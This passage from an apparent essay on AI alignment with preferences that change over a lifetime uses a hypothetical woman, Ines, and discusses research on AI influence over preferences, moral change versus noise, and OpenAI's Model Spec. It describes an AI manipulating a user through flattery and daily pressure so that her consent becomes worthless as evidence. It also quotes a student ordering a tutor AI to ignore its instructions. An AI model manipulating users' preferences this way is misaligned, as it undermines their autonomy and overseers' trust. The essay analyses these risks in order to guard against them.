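When Ines starts a sentence like that and trails off, her AI can wait for the rest or suggest an ending, and either choice may affect what she goes on to think.

Unambiguous desirability works better as a limit on what the AI does without being asked. The AI should not have pressed the memory device on Ines at 40, because nobody had asked it to and she objected. When she makes the request herself at 60, the AI should not treat her right to decide as another score to weigh against her earlier self's.

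### Consent that the AI produced

After the five periods, Ines sincerely says she is glad the AI persuaded her. Her gladness would be good evidence that the device suits her if she had decided by herself, but it is much weaker evidence when a skilled persuader has influenced her.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the device is good for her, and that people who decide without pressure accept 60% of the devices that are good for them and 10% of those that are bad. Her acceptance would then raise the chance that this one is good to about 86%. But if the AI can get people to accept 95% of the good devices and 90% of the bad ones, her acceptance raises it only to about 51%, because she would probably have said yes whether the device was good or bad.

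Most people would approve if a teacher made a reluctant boy sit through a reading lesson worth −10 to him, after which he loved books and every lesson was worth +4. Yet the numbers are the same as in Ines's case. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. We therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether a change of mind was legitimate. We also need to know how it came about.

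To judge a method of persuasion, it helps to ask whether it would also have persuaded Ines if the device had been bad for her. Flattery and daily pressure would have worked just as well, but accurate figures on complications would not, because the figures would have been worse and put her off. So the AI can give her facts that she can check, and answer her questions, without making her later consent worthless.

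Ines may also have wishes about the influence itself. At 30 she might say that she does not mind changing her view but does not want her AI to try to change it. An instruction in ordinary words can easily express this wish, but Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot express it directly, because its reward functions score what happens and not the move from one state of mind to another.

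The 90-day delay gives less protection here than against a bad mood, because the AI could keep persuading her all 90 days. Her AI should keep a record of everything it has told her about enhancement, including what it raised unprompted. Before an irreversible operation, a person or another AI that took no part in those conversations could read the record and ask her why she now wants the operation.

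### Noise or a real change?

Even without persuasion, an AI that learns from people's choices has to work out which changes in those choices are meaningful. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as their number of dependent children and the years of life they would gain. Participants took part in up to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognize them.

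Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, an average of 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual choice, with higher rates for pairs that involved harder trade-offs. These people had not become ill or lived through decades of new experience, and most had seen the same pair only days before.

Much of this could be noise. If a woman never changes her mind but picks the wrong patient by accident 10% of the time, an AI that compares two of her answers about the same pair of patients will find that they disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

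But accidents should be about as common after two days as after ten, whereas real changes accumulate. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some people had changed how they decide.

Even a steady shift in people's choices is hard to interpret. Some participants relied more and more on the factor they considered most important. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI should follow their later choices, or they may have tired of reading about eight factors, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well.

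Existing technical remedies have the same difficulty. Some training methods give more weight to recent choices, which helps if people have really changed but exaggerates the effect of one session when the person was tired. Others treat inconsistent choices as errors, which filters out that session but could also filter out the start of a real change.

A rough calculation shows why Ines's AI should wait for more than one surprising answer. Suppose that 2% of refusers change their minds in a given year, and that on any occasion 10% of people give an answer that does not reflect their settled view. If Ines says she would accept an implant, the chance that she has changed her mind is about 16%. The chance rises to about 62% if she says so on two separate occasions, and to about 94% after three. This assumes that one unrepresentative answer does not make another more likely, which would be false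 if she was depressed for a month. Asking her why she would accept the implant could settle the matter after the first answer.

The study lasted only days and used hypothetical decisions about strangers, so it cannot show how often people change their minds about their own bodies over thirty years.

### Should an AI follow preferences at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to the assumption that an AI's job is to satisfy a person's preferences. People's preferences adapt to what is available and change as people learn and reflect. People also change their preferences on purpose, for instance by practicing an art to appreciate it better.

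One common solution is to follow what a person would want if she were better informed. This works when her wishes change because she learns something, such as that an operation has become safer. It does not help if Ines knew all the facts at both 30 and 60 but came to care about different things, because neither set of wishes is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider combining the wishes of a person's past, present and future selves. They object that somebody would have to choose the weights, as with Pettigrew's proposal, and that combining wishes this way treats one person as a mere collection of moments.

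*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) combines them differently. In its example, an AI books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. The AI treats each friend at each stage as a separate individual and multiplies their levels of satisfaction, so leaving any one of them very unhappy sharply lowers the whole score.

In Ines's case, multiplying her satisfaction at 30 by her satisfaction at 60 favors compromise. Suppose she would rate refusing for life 9 out of 10 at 30 and 2 at 60, and would rate getting an implant at 60 as 3 at 30 and 8 at 60. The products are 18 for refusing and 24 for the implant. She might rate a removable device that she used only at work 6 at both ages, for a product of 36. This gives her AI a reason to look for such options and mention them, but not to withhold the implant if she has considered the compromise and turned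 it down.

Klassen and colleagues also suggest that an AI can serve different people's values at different times. If we treat Ines's selves this way, Ines at 30 has had her turn, since she lived without enhancement for three decades. She might reply that she wanted her whole life to go that way, not just a turn.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should instead aim for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and does not pretend to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind her requests, which can sometimes take priority over the requests themselves. It lets those values change in acceptable ways, without manipulating them or holding them fixed.

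This fits most of Ines's life well. At 45 her AI would notice that a panicked demand conflicts with values she still holds, and would slow down. At 60 it would recognize that the values themselves had changed, and would help. The difficulty is that people who disagree about Alice and Bob will also disagree about which changes are "acceptable". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to settle such standards collectively.

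The old incentive could also return through training. They propose training assistants on human judgments of good assistance. If those judgments come from users the assistant has already won over, training will again reward it for winning people over. People outside the conversation would make better judges.

### What OpenAI tells its models about old instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's basic rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with the models, then instructions from users. When two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. If a model cannot tell whether a user has moved on to something new, it should lean toward assuming the earlier context still matters, while considering how much time has passed.

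Under this rule, Ines's request at 60 replaces her refusal at 30, as it does in law. But her demand in the crisis at 45 also replaces it, because the rule goes by the order of messages, which doesn't show whether she had capacity. Other parts of the document soften the rule by letting the model politely object when a request seems to go against a user's interests, although it should respect the user's final decision. The model should also ask for confirmation before a high-stakes action if the user may have made a mistake, and be careful about irreversible steps.

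Ines could not reliably bind herself with an ordinary instruction, because her next instruction could cancel it, but a developer could bind her. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told an AI mathematics tutor not to give students the full solution, and a student who orders it to ignore its instructions still gets only hints. A company could build a care system this way, so that users who had chosen a 90-day delay could not switch it off with a later message. Whether Ines can have a Ulysses contract with her AI may therefore depend on which product she buys.

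Long conversations also tend to favor the later self, because the software shortens a ChatGPT conversation when it grows too long for the model to process. It gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts, so Ines's careful explanation at 30 could drop out while last week's complaint stays in. Her refusal and her reasons need a permanent place in her records, where the AI will consult them whenever the subject comes up.

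The document forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. But it lets a developer deploy a model as a car salesman, so it would not obviously prevent an implant seller from running an AI that recommends its implants.

OpenAI revised these rules in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the advice as adjusting to a user's history without generalizing too far from it or overriding the details of a request, and finds the ranking of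 instructions fundamentally unchanged.

Under the most relevant new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that a user could regret something on reflection, such as sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A prediction that Ines will want an implant at 60 therefore doesn't entitle her AI to start preparing her for one at 30. When she is 60, the AI may warn her that she could regret the implant, but it may not refuse on the basis of that prediction.

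These are statements of intent. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI itself says the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its comparable document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A character-based approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgment in a case like the crisis at 45. That could help if the model correctly recognizes that Ines is panicking, but she would find it harder to predict at 30 what her AI will do.

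### Which self does a preference predictor predict?

Once Ines has lost capacity, her AI may have no later instruction to follow. Her surrogate might then use a model, like the one Earp and colleagues defend, that predicts her choice from her past records. Such a model's overall accuracy does not show which version of a person it predicts.

In a test on 100 people, 20 of whom changed their minds in the years before they lost capacity, a model that always repeats each person's oldest recorded view would score 80%. It would be wrong about all 20 who changed, the people for whom the choice between earlier and later selves matters. Testers should therefore report separate results for people who changed, and compare the predictions with both their earlier and their later views.

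The kidney study gives some idea of what they might find. Keswani and colleagues trained models on participants' choices and tested them on other choices by the same people. For two kinds of model trained on one person at a time, error rates were clearly higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, with a gap of 16 percentage points for one of them. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed since training. If that can happen within two weeks, a model trained on Ines at 50 may be a poor guide to what she thought at 80. (One of the study's authors, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.)

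Developers influence which version of a person the model predicts when they choose its data. If they give equal weight to data from her whole life, the model will tend to repeat her older views, as Marchegiani warned. If they use only data from her last two years, it will reflect her most recent thinking, but early dementia may already have affected what she said. The best target is usually her settled view in the last period when she clearly had capacity, because she would have been entitled to act on it.

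Her surrogate could also ask for three predictions, based on her records up to age 50, 65 and 79. If all three agree, it hardly matters which self the model predicts. If they differ, the surrogate can check whether she gave a reason around the time of the change.

The AI's own influence affects all of these predictions. If it spent the years from 40 to 45 urging her to get a memory device, a model trained on her later messages will predict that she wants one, and the prediction will look like independent support for what the AI recommended. A surrogate needs the AI's side of the conversations to check for this, and should give the prediction little weight without it.
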